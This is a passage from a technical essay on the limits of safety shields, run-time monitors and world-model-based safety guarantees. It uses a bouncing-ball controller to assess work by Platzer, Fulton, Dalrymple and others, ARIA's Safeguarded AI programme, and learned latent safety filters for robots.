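Platzer points out that a real ball violates both monitors because it loses speed at every bounce. The safety proof for the lossless ball is correct, but it doesn't apply to any real ball. Checking the equation also reveals smaller errors. For example, the earlier ball that loses an extra 0.02 m/s per control period starts at 5.00 m and 2.08 m/s and ends at about 5.159 m and 1.079 m/s. The left side of the equation is then 3.12 and the right side is 3.16.

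Sensor errors would make an exact equation fail just as easily. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) therefore extends the method to monitors that allow for uncertain measurements. Rounding causes a similar problem because the formulas use real numbers, which processors can only approximate. Platzer describes VeriPhy, a tool chain that turns the monitors into machine code and proves each translation step correct.

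### The same check on a grid

Synthesizing a shield from samples produces lists of successor cells, which are most of what a model monitor needs. The finished shield doesn't need these lists, but if the designer keeps them, the controller can note the current list at each decision and check one period later whether the plant's actual cell is on it. If it isn't, the monitor raises an alarm. This tests the transfer condition one transition at a time. The monitor would take little memory, since the ball's table has about nine million entries, but the published sampled shields don't appear to include one.

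The monitor would also raise false alarms. If the table misses 0.5% of transitions, even a plant that matches the simulator perfectly would still trigger about six per game.

The alarm would also miss real errors. An extra loss of 0.02 m/s is a full cell width, but most of the shifted landing points fall in cells that the list contains for other reasons. The grid arithmetic for a ball in flight gives an alarm in only about one period in twenty. That is still about every two seconds, which is often enough to notice a persistent error but not to catch a single bad step.

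A finer check is to run the simulator from the measured state and compare its prediction with the next measurement. Judging by the synthesis times, one run takes about ten microseconds. With a good speed sensor, the comparison would reveal the loss of 0.02 m/s in the first period. It is a useful addition to the lists, which test what the safety argument needs, because it can show an error while the error is still harmless.

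### What an alarm can still save

The monitor can raise an alarm only after the unexpected step. In the earlier example, the ball passes 4 m at 7 m/s, and a shield built for bounces of at least 85% wrongly lets the player skip the hit. A bounce of 83% sends the ball up at 9.37 m/s instead of at least 9.60 m/s. The difference is eleven cells, so the monitor raises an alarm at the next decision, but the ball is already too slow for any strategy to guarantee saving it.

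At 9 m/s the same alarm would have been useful. The ball would return at 5.60 m/s, and a player who immediately switched to a shield for 83% could keep it bouncing, given perfect timing. The lowest speed at which skipping one hit is safe for the real ball is 8.07 m/s, so the alarm comes in time only when the shield's decision was already correct.

The rescue at 9 m/s also requires a second shield, built from a model that fits the real ball. In ModelPlex, a failed check triggers a fallback action, and whether the safety proof covers that action depends on why the check failed. If the controller made a bad choice, the model still fits the plant and the proof still covers the fallback. But if the model monitor's check failed, the observation contradicts the model that the proof depends on. For example, if a car's brake responds one period late and the designer calculated the stopping distance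 without that delay, full braking is a poor fallback. A fallback is more trustworthy if it works under many different models.

### Keeping several models in play

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, build this idea into the controller. It starts with a set $M_0$ of candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. At each step $t$, it may take only actions that are safe under every model still in the set:

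$$A_t = \{\, a \mid a \text{ is safe in } s_t \text{ under every } m \in M_t \,\}.$$

It then observes the next state and removes the models that don't allow it:

$$M_{t+1} = \{\, m \in M_t \mid m \text{ allows the step from } s_t \text{ to } s_{t+1} \text{ under } a_t \,\}.$$

The system stays safe if one of the candidate models is accurate. An accurate model allows everything that happens, so observations never rule it out, and the controller takes only actions that are safe under every remaining model. Unlike an alarm, this protects the plant before the controller knows which model is right. Removing a wrong model can only add permitted actions, so the controller becomes less cautious as it learns. In one version, it deliberately chooses safe actions for which the models predict different outcomes.

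The candidate models come from edits that change a model's equations and its safety proof together. An engineer can insert a measured value for a parameter, add a disturbance, or let a stationary obstacle move in a circle. One such edit fits linear equations to data and needs no initial model.

The main experiment simulates cruise control with an unknown factor that multiplies the car's acceleration. The factor stays constant within an episode of up to 100 steps but may change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes, while an earlier method by Fulton and Platzer that also used monitors but had only one model had 204. In a second simulation, a car crosses an intersection and then avoids a pedestrian who may step into the road. The experiments deliberately included the true model among the candidates, so they confirm the theorem but don't show how often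 engineers would manage to include an accurate model for a real car.

To apply this to sampled shields, the controller could keep one table of successors per candidate simulator and remove a simulator whenever the plant reaches a cell its table doesn't list. But if the accurate simulator's table is missing successors, the controller can remove that simulator, and the safety proof then fails. At a miss rate of 0.5%, this would happen after 20 seconds on average. To prevent it, the tables would have to include every successor, as JuliaReach's do. Fulton and Platzer also assume that some action is always safe under all remaining models, and solving a separate game for each candidate doesn't ensure that.

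Observation wouldn't help with the ball's bounce. The natural candidates are ranges with different lower ends, such as 0.83, 0.85 and 0.87, and the same upper end. A bounce of 0.84 eliminates the last two, but no bounce can eliminate the first without eliminating the others, because the first range contains them. The controller must therefore obey the first candidate, which is the strictest, for the whole game. The method is much better suited to quantities that are unknown but fixed, such as a drone's mass.

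### Learning the transitions instead

A more radical approach drops the hand-written model and estimates the transitions from the environment's data. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version, in which a learning agent explores while a second algorithm builds a finite automaton from the agent's experience. The algorithm merges situations that seem to behave alike, so the shield can block an action that caused trouble in a similar situation, even if it has not yet done so in the current one.

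Waga and colleagues' shield treats actions it has never seen as safe, since blocking them would stop the agent from learning, so it can't prevent the first accident of each kind. They prove safety only in the limit, once the agent has explored enough for the automaton to cover the system's behavior. In a gridworld with two robots, the shield cut the average number of training episodes with undesired behavior from 6,996 to 5,623. In a simulated car race, the reduction was 77%. Gridworld controllers trained with the shield completed 73% of test episodes safely, compared with 80% for those trained without it, probably because the shield had also blocked useful exploration.

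In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original sampled shields, assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The agent counts the transitions it observes, and every 1,000 episodes the algorithm uses these counts to compute new probability intervals and a new shield. The shield allows an action if, under the worst probabilities in the intervals, the agent can still continue with at least a 95% chance of staying safe for 100 steps. If no action qualifies, the shield allows the safest action and any others within one percentage point of it.

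During the first 1,000 episodes, the shield has no data and relies mostly on this second rule. The agent also ignores the shield in 5% of its steps and picks a random action, because a cautious shield might otherwise prevent it from discovering that an unfamiliar route is safe. Brorholt and colleagues found that without this exception the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments.

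In most environments, a shield built from estimated probabilities allowed about as many violations during training as one built from the true probabilities. The trained policies still failed in 8.3% of episodes in an aircraft task, about 4% in three other environments and none in the fifth. The estimator used for these results has no finite-data guarantee. Another estimator tested has one, but it needs more data and sometimes failed to produce intervals that were precise enough.

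More caution didn't always make the agent safer. In the aircraft task, the agent found an imperfect route early and used it often, which narrowed that route's intervals. Less explored routes looked worse only because their intervals were wide, so the shield forced the agent to stay on the imperfect route.

The strongest guarantee comes from the robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, who collect the data before building the shield. With 95% confidence, every policy that follows the shield keeps the probability of a violation below a chosen limit, both during and after training. The limits in their experiments include 5% for one version of the game Pacman and a lenient 50% for a version in which Pacman slips. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds. Even 45 episodes without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of 6.4%, so the evidence for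 the 5% limit comes mainly from the proof.

This shield needs between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state and action. With too few, the sets of possible probabilities are so large that no shield can meet the limit, as happened in slippery Pacman. No number of samples can prove that an unseen transition is impossible, so the designer must either know which transitions exist or assume a minimum probability for each.

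| Method | What its proof covers | Data | Violations while learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-model learning, Fulton and Platzer | No violations if one candidate model is accurate | Observations during operation | None in 1,000 cruise-control episodes |
| Dynamic shield, Waga and colleagues | Safety in the limit | 100,000 to 500,000 training steps | 20% fewer unsafe episodes in the gridworld, 77% fewer in the car race |
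| Adaptive shield, Brorholt and colleagues | With the default estimator, only convergence of the probabilities | The agent's own episodes | Mostly similar to a shield that knows the true probabilities |
| Robust shield, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Violation probability below the limit, with 95% confidence | 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action | No protection while collecting data |

### Were the unknown environments real?

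Using data from the plant replaces the gap between simulator and plant with statistical error and assumptions about which transitions exist. In all these experiments, however, the "unknown" environment was another program. The algorithms had no access to its equations or probabilities, but it had none of the noise, wear and sensor faults of a real machine.

Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, report that their shield, which they tested in gridworlds, copes with differences between simulation and reality without retraining. The shield helps the agent find a good route after a change, but its safety proof assumes a given model with exactly the true transitions and a separately supplied fallback controller.

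Applying the data-driven methods to a continuous hybrid plant is harder still. Waga and colleagues used a car race with simulated physics, but they gave the shield a discretized view and removed any randomness that the shield couldn't observe as a move by the environment. The adaptive shield's environments have between 202 and 2,000 states. The robust shield can leave out details that don't affect safety, such as the coins in Pacman, but all the states in a group must have the same probability of moving to any given other group. The ball's cells don't meet this condition, because where the ball lands depends on where in the cell it starts. DARSY, the tool with inflated boxes, handles this with a Lipschitz constant, but the ball's motion has no such constant at a bounce.

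The amount of data would be a problem even if the cells were exact. The ball has 1.8 million combinations of cell and action. Suppose every possible successor has a probability of at least 1%. Ruling out unseen successors for all combinations at once, with 95% confidence, then takes roughly 2,000 observations of each combination. At 0.1 seconds per observation, that is more than eleven years of play, and someone would have to put the ball into each starting state. Many of these states lie in the region where the ball is already lost.

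It takes less work to keep the simulator and use the plant's data only to correct the table. Whenever the plant lands in an unlisted cell, the designer adds that cell and solves the game again, which makes the shield stricter. But each missing entry is found only when the plant makes that transition, and near the edge of the winning region a single unlisted transition may already cause a failure. Widening every entry by the largest error observed so far would correct many cells at once, but it is enough only if the errors are no larger in states the plant hasn't visited. After either correction, the current state may also lie outside the new winning region.

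### When the plant changes

All these methods accumulate evidence, which is a disadvantage if the plant changes over time. Brorholt and colleagues explicitly assume a static environment. Suppose an action slips 1% of the time in its first 10,000 uses, and then a worn part raises the rate to 10%. An estimate that weights all observations equally takes another 8,000 uses to reach 5%. Until the estimate catches up, the confidence interval can be narrow and still exclude the true rate. Discarding old data speeds up the response but widens the intervals, which may make it impossible to synthesize a shield.

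Eliminating models has a similar weakness. A model of a worn brake is wrong for a new car, so the controller removes it, and the model is then missing when the brake wears down. Fulton and Platzer restore the full set between subtasks, such as the intersection and the crosswalk. This is sound only if the state at that moment is a safe starting point under every restored model, which the designer has to establish in advance.

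*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) replaces the list of models with bounds on unknown quantities. The controller relies on these bounds, and an inference module tightens them during operation. The underlying proof has to be monotone in the bounds, presumably so that a tighter bound never turns a safe state into an unsafe one. If the plant drifts, the bounds may have to be loosened, and the current state may not be safe under the looser bounds.

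A "dynamic shield" may adapt to a changing safety requirement rather than a changing plant. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) describes a shield that adapts quickly when a robot discovers new obstacles, while the robot's response to a command stays the same.

A monitor works best when the plant drifts gradually. If the ball slowly loses its bounce, the first bounces outside the modelled range will be only slightly too weak, and most will occur while the ball still has energy to spare. The player can then switch to a stricter shield, if the designer has prepared one. If the bat suddenly breaks, there is no such margin, and the monitor detects the failure only after the first missed hit.

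## What follows for safety guarantees that rest on a world model?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of sufficiently risky AI systems should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee consists of a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The bouncing ball's shield is a small instance of this idea, with the simulator as the world model, the set of safe states as the specification, and the program that solves the game as the verifier.

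They support proofs largely by arguing against relying on tests. Testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. Their other example is bridges. About 25% of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade. But engineers achieved that low rate without proving that any bridge would stand.

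### How accurate does the model have to be?

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. A trained black-box simulator is at Level 1, just above having no model. Level 3 requires causal models that human experts have fully audited, and Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no model, because the guarantee would hold in every possible world.

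The ball's simulator is hard to place on this scale because experts could easily audit its few equations, but the synthesis algorithm doesn't use them. Level 4 is close to the transfer condition, with the laws of physics in place of the plant. The abstract model must allow whatever the detailed dynamics can do. Even a Level 4 model would depend on some facts that have to be measured, such as the ball's weakest bounce. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly acknowledge that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

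They don't expect the model to be perfect, but it should use probabilities where there is a basis for them and ranges where there is none, as with the drone's unknown mass. It should cover every effect that matters to the specification and, "if feasible", overestimate the set of possible behaviors. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that converges with more computation.

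A footnote gives a simple rule for model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in each of $n$ steps, a policy that is safe in the model should be safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

For this to hold, $\varepsilon$ has to limit the chance of an error at every step, whatever happened earlier. A shield that decides ten times a second makes about 315 million decisions a year, so $\varepsilon$ has to be about 3 in 100 billion to give 99% confidence in a safe year. The rule is useful for short tasks, but a system that runs for years needs a margin that the model's errors never exceed.

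### A proof about the model and a proof about the world

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that this kind of guarantee is unattainable for the threats that matter most. Proofs apply to systems of symbols and rules, and nobody has a complete set of rules for chemistry or biology. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used a formal tool to check software for its Mars landing. The check covered bugs in the program's design, but not the descent or a broken transistor.

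Dickson adds that even a perfect model needs data about the starting state, and nobody can measure a human body precisely enough to predict what a new virus will do to it. Dickson also notes that if a DNA synthesizer comes with a proof that it can't make dangerous sequences, the buyer can't easily check that the proof describes the machine they received. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the biological proposals would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

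The verified racing-car controller that crashed in every run in the unmodified hallway supports the core of this objection.

Dickson mostly attacks the hope of a zero failure rate, while Dalrymple and colleagues would also accept a limit on the probability of harm. Accepting such a limit narrows the disagreement less than it seems to, because if the weakest bounce in the simulator is wrong, a failure probability of one in a million computed with that simulator is as unreliable as a proof that relies on it.

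Dalrymple and colleagues answer the expected objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that any safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They are right, and this is the best argument for the approach. For example, the ball's designers had to write down the 85% figure, so anyone can ask where it comes from.

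Their other reply is less convincing. They argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would itself show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But a guarantee needs a model that is accurate wherever the system might go, not just along the one path a plan follows. For example, someone who wants the ball to stop bouncing only has to know that it stops if nobody hits it, but the shield needs correct successors in hundreds of thousands of cells.

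In the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, makes the more practical argument that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems because they can design verifiable ones. He also cited forecasts that AI would reach the level of a human PhD at proving theorems by 2026. AI has since settled famous open problems with computer-checked proofs, so the verifier is no longer the obvious bottleneck, but faster proofs don't make the world model more accurate.

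### Do the usual remedies carry over?

The ball's shield is a favourable case for the remedies that defenders of model-based guarantees rely on. One remedy is to replace the single model with a conservative set of models, which works for the ball as long as the allowed error is small enough to leave some winning cells.

For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues again suggest allowing a set of possible actions and verifying the system against all of them. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 6.25 m to stop. A pedestrian on the kerb, 1 m from the car's path, can step into it in half a second. If the model allows this at any moment, the car can't safely pass anyone standing there at that speed. The designer has to either slow the car down a great deal or assume, without proof, that people on the kerb mostly stay there.

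A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach by Nora Ammann, another co-author, asks how anyone would build a sound overapproximation of human psychology. The pedestrian example suggests that soundness is the easy part, since a model in which people may do anything is sound. The hard part is excluding enough behaviour to make the system useful without excluding anything people actually do.

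Restricting the domain helps if the system can detect whether it is still inside that domain. For example, a shield can keep a robot arm below a tested impact speed because the arm measures its own speed, but the shield can't enforce the condition that the arm's mounting stays rigid unless a sensor detects tilting.

Safety guarantees that rest on a world model are conditional, and a run-time monitor checks part of the condition. Another comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls run-time monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. That would be true if the guarantee were unconditional. But the monitor's alarm may come too late, as it can for the ball. Stopping an AI system is no fallback once it has sent a message or published a dangerous design.

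### What the ball has that the wider world lacks

The ball's shield needs only two measurements, height and velocity, which it takes ten times a second. A wider model can't be limited to a short list of variables. A commenter on Dickson's essay imagines a program whose harmless-looking requests happen to trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. To rule this out, the model would have to include every server the program might reach, along with each server's bugs. Biology is even harder to model, because nobody has the equivalent of its source code.

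Experiments with a ball are also easy to repeat. But nobody can release a pathogen or crash an economy even once to calibrate a model, so the evidence has to come from parts of the system, from history or from other models.

One-step checks, which keep the ball's errors from accumulating, also lose much of their value. If an AI system gives medical or political advice, the harm may appear years later and have many other causes. The model then has to predict the whole period without correction, and before a monitor can compare the prediction with the outcome, the system will have given the same advice to many other people.

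The plant may also change because of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, which would make an earlier million safe miles less informative. This problem doesn't arise with a ball, which doesn't learn how its player behaves. Dalrymple and colleagues advise assuming that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations.

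This doesn't rule out guarantees for well-chosen parts of a larger system. A pump, a warehouse robot or a chip may meet most of these conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues allow mixtures, with a rigorous model for the engineered parts and a weaker one for the social environment. The strength of the combined claim then depends on how much it relies on the weaker model.

### Safeguarded AI moves towards software

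The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into work on these ideas. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a programme that has changed considerably since its launch. Dalrymple, who started it, is now a technical adviser, and Ammann has taken over as director.

The Safeguarded AI programme originally planned to show that frontier AI could control business- and safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper". In the programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that AI advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. The programme cancelled its machine-learning strand and moved the strand's £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. In an interview published by ARIA in November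 2025, the programme's leadership explained that general AI progress would probably supply many of the capabilities the strand was meant to develop.

ARIA also dropped a planned second funding round for cyber-physical applications and made cybersecurity the first priority, although existing cyber-physical projects will run to their scheduled end. It later announced £22 million for eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in 2027.

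ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not to a failure of physical guarantees. Still, the change moves the work to where model error is smallest. In software verification the plant is a program, as in the gridworlds with automatically translated models, and the remaining gap comes from hardware faults and whatever the specification leaves out. Ammann cites verified software components that withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This is strong evidence that the software is secure, but it doesn't show whether the helicopter flies safely in a storm.

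The thesis still includes physical systems as a later goal. It describes a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, certified as a whole, and planning tools with guarantees "relative to a formal model". Ammann also expects trust to depend mainly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. People would then have to audit both carefully, including assumptions like the ball's 85%.

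### Safety filters inside a learned model

Much recent work in robotics uses world models learned from recordings rather than written by hand. A neural network called an encoder compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent, and a second network predicts the next latent from the current one and the robot's action. This is a Level 1 world model on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues.

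A latent safety filter does the job of a shield in such a model. It relies on a function $V$ that, in its basic form, satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\{\,l(z),\ \max_a V(z')\,\},$$

where $l(z)$ is negative if latent $z$ represents a failure and $z'$ is the predicted next latent under action $a$. If $V(z)$ is negative, the model predicts failure whatever the robot does. The latents where $V$ is not negative play the part of the winning cells $W$.

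The shield's game requires safety for every listed successor, while this equation covers only the predicted one. The shield is also computed from samples on a grid, which is impossible in practice for a latent space. With just 32 dimensions and two sample points per dimension, each cell would need 4.3 billion points. Designers therefore train another network to approximate $V$ on imagined runs, and its errors add to those of the world model.

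A world model's predicted runs can be badly wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which the training data never showed a car entering a forbidden region. When the model had to predict what would happen there, it predicted that the car would teleport to a safe place. To address this, the paper trains several networks to predict the next latent state and treats strong disagreement between them as a failure, so that the filter keeps the system away from unfamiliar situations.

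In a simulated test with 1,000 starting positions, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. It failed in 41% of runs without a filter, in 30% with an ordinary latent filter and in 20% with the new one. Runs that ended without success or failure rose from 1% to 8%. On a real arm playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, and the new filter again prevented more failures than the ordinary one.

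The method's statistical guarantee limits false alarms, meaning that transitions like those in the training data will rarely be flagged as unfamiliar. It doesn't limit how often the filter accepts a dangerous unfamiliar transition, and Seo and colleagues say they don't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction, like simulators that share a wrong parameter. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) put a simulated car on a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement score hardly changed, and the car hit an obstacle. Their filter compares each predicted latent with the one inferred from the next camera image. It then uses the lowest value of $V$ in a ball around its next prediction, with a radius based on recent errors. This is inflation with an error bound that the robot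 updates as it moves.

The new filter was tested on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Four filters were each run on 60 recorded throws that had failed and 60 that had succeeded, for a total of 480 runs. The conditions were normal operation, a sudden jerk, and camera images that were ten steps old. With the old images, the new filter rescued about twice as many failed throws as the best of the others.

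Cao and Bansal also prove a limit on how often the actual error exceeds the radius. With their hardware settings, in at least 75% of runs the share of such steps is at most

$$0.2 + 0.25 + \frac{17}{T},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. At 15 steps per second, this allows errors outside the radius in 56% of the steps of a ten-second run, and for runs of two seconds or less it allows them in every step, whereas the induction behind a shield tolerates none. Cao and Bansal say themselves that the method reacts to errors after they occur and gives no formal safety guarantee.

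### When the latent hides the danger

An error check in latent space can't show what information the encoder discarded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies encoders that map safe and unsafe states to similar latents, so that a filter has to accept both or refuse both. The ball's grid over energy and height, which left no safe cells, probably has a simple version of the same problem.

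Mootz and colleagues divide latents and actions into cells and measure the fraction of safe transitions that fall in the same cell as an unsafe one. They prove that a filter with one decision per cell must refuse at least this fraction of safe transitions to avoid accepting any unsafe transition in the data. In a visual navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels had the lowest fraction. At the same permitted error rate, its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

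That error rate, $\delta$, is an upper bound on the probability that the filter accepts an unsafe action. The bound requires at least $1/\delta - 1$ recorded unsafe actions from the same distribution as those the filter will face, which is 99 examples for an error rate of 1% and 999,999 for one in a million. Each example is an action from which the backup controller couldn't recover. Few people would collect a million of those on a physical robot, and collecting them in a simulator reintroduces the gap between simulator and plant. The bound also applies to each unsafe proposal separately, so a planner that makes many of them will eventually get one accepted.

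A proof about the latent state can carry over to the real system. Mootz and colleagues cite work showing that this requires a safety margin proportional to the largest error of the latent dynamics, and they add a second margin for states that the encoder fails to distinguish. Computing either margin requires the true state, which a robot with only a camera does not have.

### Do learned simulators predict success on hardware?

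Other groups use learned world models to test robot policies instead of filtering them. The model generates video of what the robot would see, the policy responds to the video, and a person or another AI model judges whether the task succeeded. *WorldEval*, *RoboWorld* and similar projects compare the results with trials on real robots. According to *GigaWorld-1* (2026), the main measure of such an evaluator is how well success rates in the model correlate with those in reality.

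By this measure, learned simulators do well. *WorldEval* (2025) reports a strong correlation in over 1,000 real trials. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a video model and more than 1,600 real trials. The two strongest numerical results come from *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which compares 4,186 generated runs with a public leaderboard of real robot results, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which describes 90 matched sessions for each policy.

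| Learned simulator | Policies compared | Agreement with real success rates |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | 8 | Accurate ranking on familiar tasks |
| *RoboWorld*, Jeon and colleagues | 8 | Correlation 0.989 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | Correlation 0.983 |

These figures are good evidence that a developer can pick the better of two policies without running both on hardware, but weak evidence for a safety guarantee, because correlation doesn't measure systematic error. If every policy failed half as often in the simulator as on the real plant, the correlation would still be 1.

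Systematic errors occur in both directions. The Veo simulator predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports slightly higher scores in the model than in reality, and both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks easier.

*DreamTrue* (2026) identifies one cause of error in world models. Earlier models sometimes showed the robot completing a task after its grasp had failed. According to a line fitted to those models' results, a policy with a true success rate of 10% would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. A new training method cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. These errors were measured against a conventional simulator, so they don't include any gap between that simulator and hardware. If a shield's table recorded a failed grasp as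 a success, it would be missing the real successor state, which is the most dangerous kind of omission.

Learned simulators are more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. The Gemini Robotics Team edited hazards into images of a robot's workspace, looked for unsafe behaviour in the generated videos and reproduced examples on real robots. This method can confirm a predicted failure, but it can't rule out failures that a simulator doesn't predict, such as the near miss on the test track.

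### How should the claim be worded?

An accurate claim names the model, the assumed gap, the evidence for that gap and the operating domain. For the 2023 ball shield it might read:

A million random 120-second games under this shield ended without a dead ball in a model where each bounce keeps 85–97% of the ball's speed and the player decides every 0.1 seconds. With 99% confidence, the chance of a dead ball in such a simulated game is below 5.3 in a million. Nobody has measured how a physical ball differs from the model.

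A shield with inflated successors could support a stronger claim. For an imaginary robot arm with invented numbers, it might read:

The arm stays clear of the guard rail at every decision if it starts in the winning region, its measured state is correct, and its next state is always within 2 mm and 1 cm/s of the simulator's prediction. A rigorous tool included this margin when computing the successors. In 3,000 random steps on this arm, with loads up to 2 kg and speeds up to 0.2 m/s, no error exceeded the margin. With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of steps drawn in the same way would exceed it.

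This wording shows readers the weak point. The first sentence has no time limit, but the evidence for its condition does not rule out a larger error once every 1,000 steps, or every 100 seconds at ten decisions per second. The arm's owner can then decide whether to pay for more measurements, a wider margin or a physical stop in front of the rail. If someone fits a heavier gripper, the first two sentences remain true, but the measurements have to be repeated.

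For the tomato-throwing arm, the claim would be that the filter rescued a certain number of throws with one arm, on one task, under three test conditions. The experiment does not support the broader claim that the filter is "safe".
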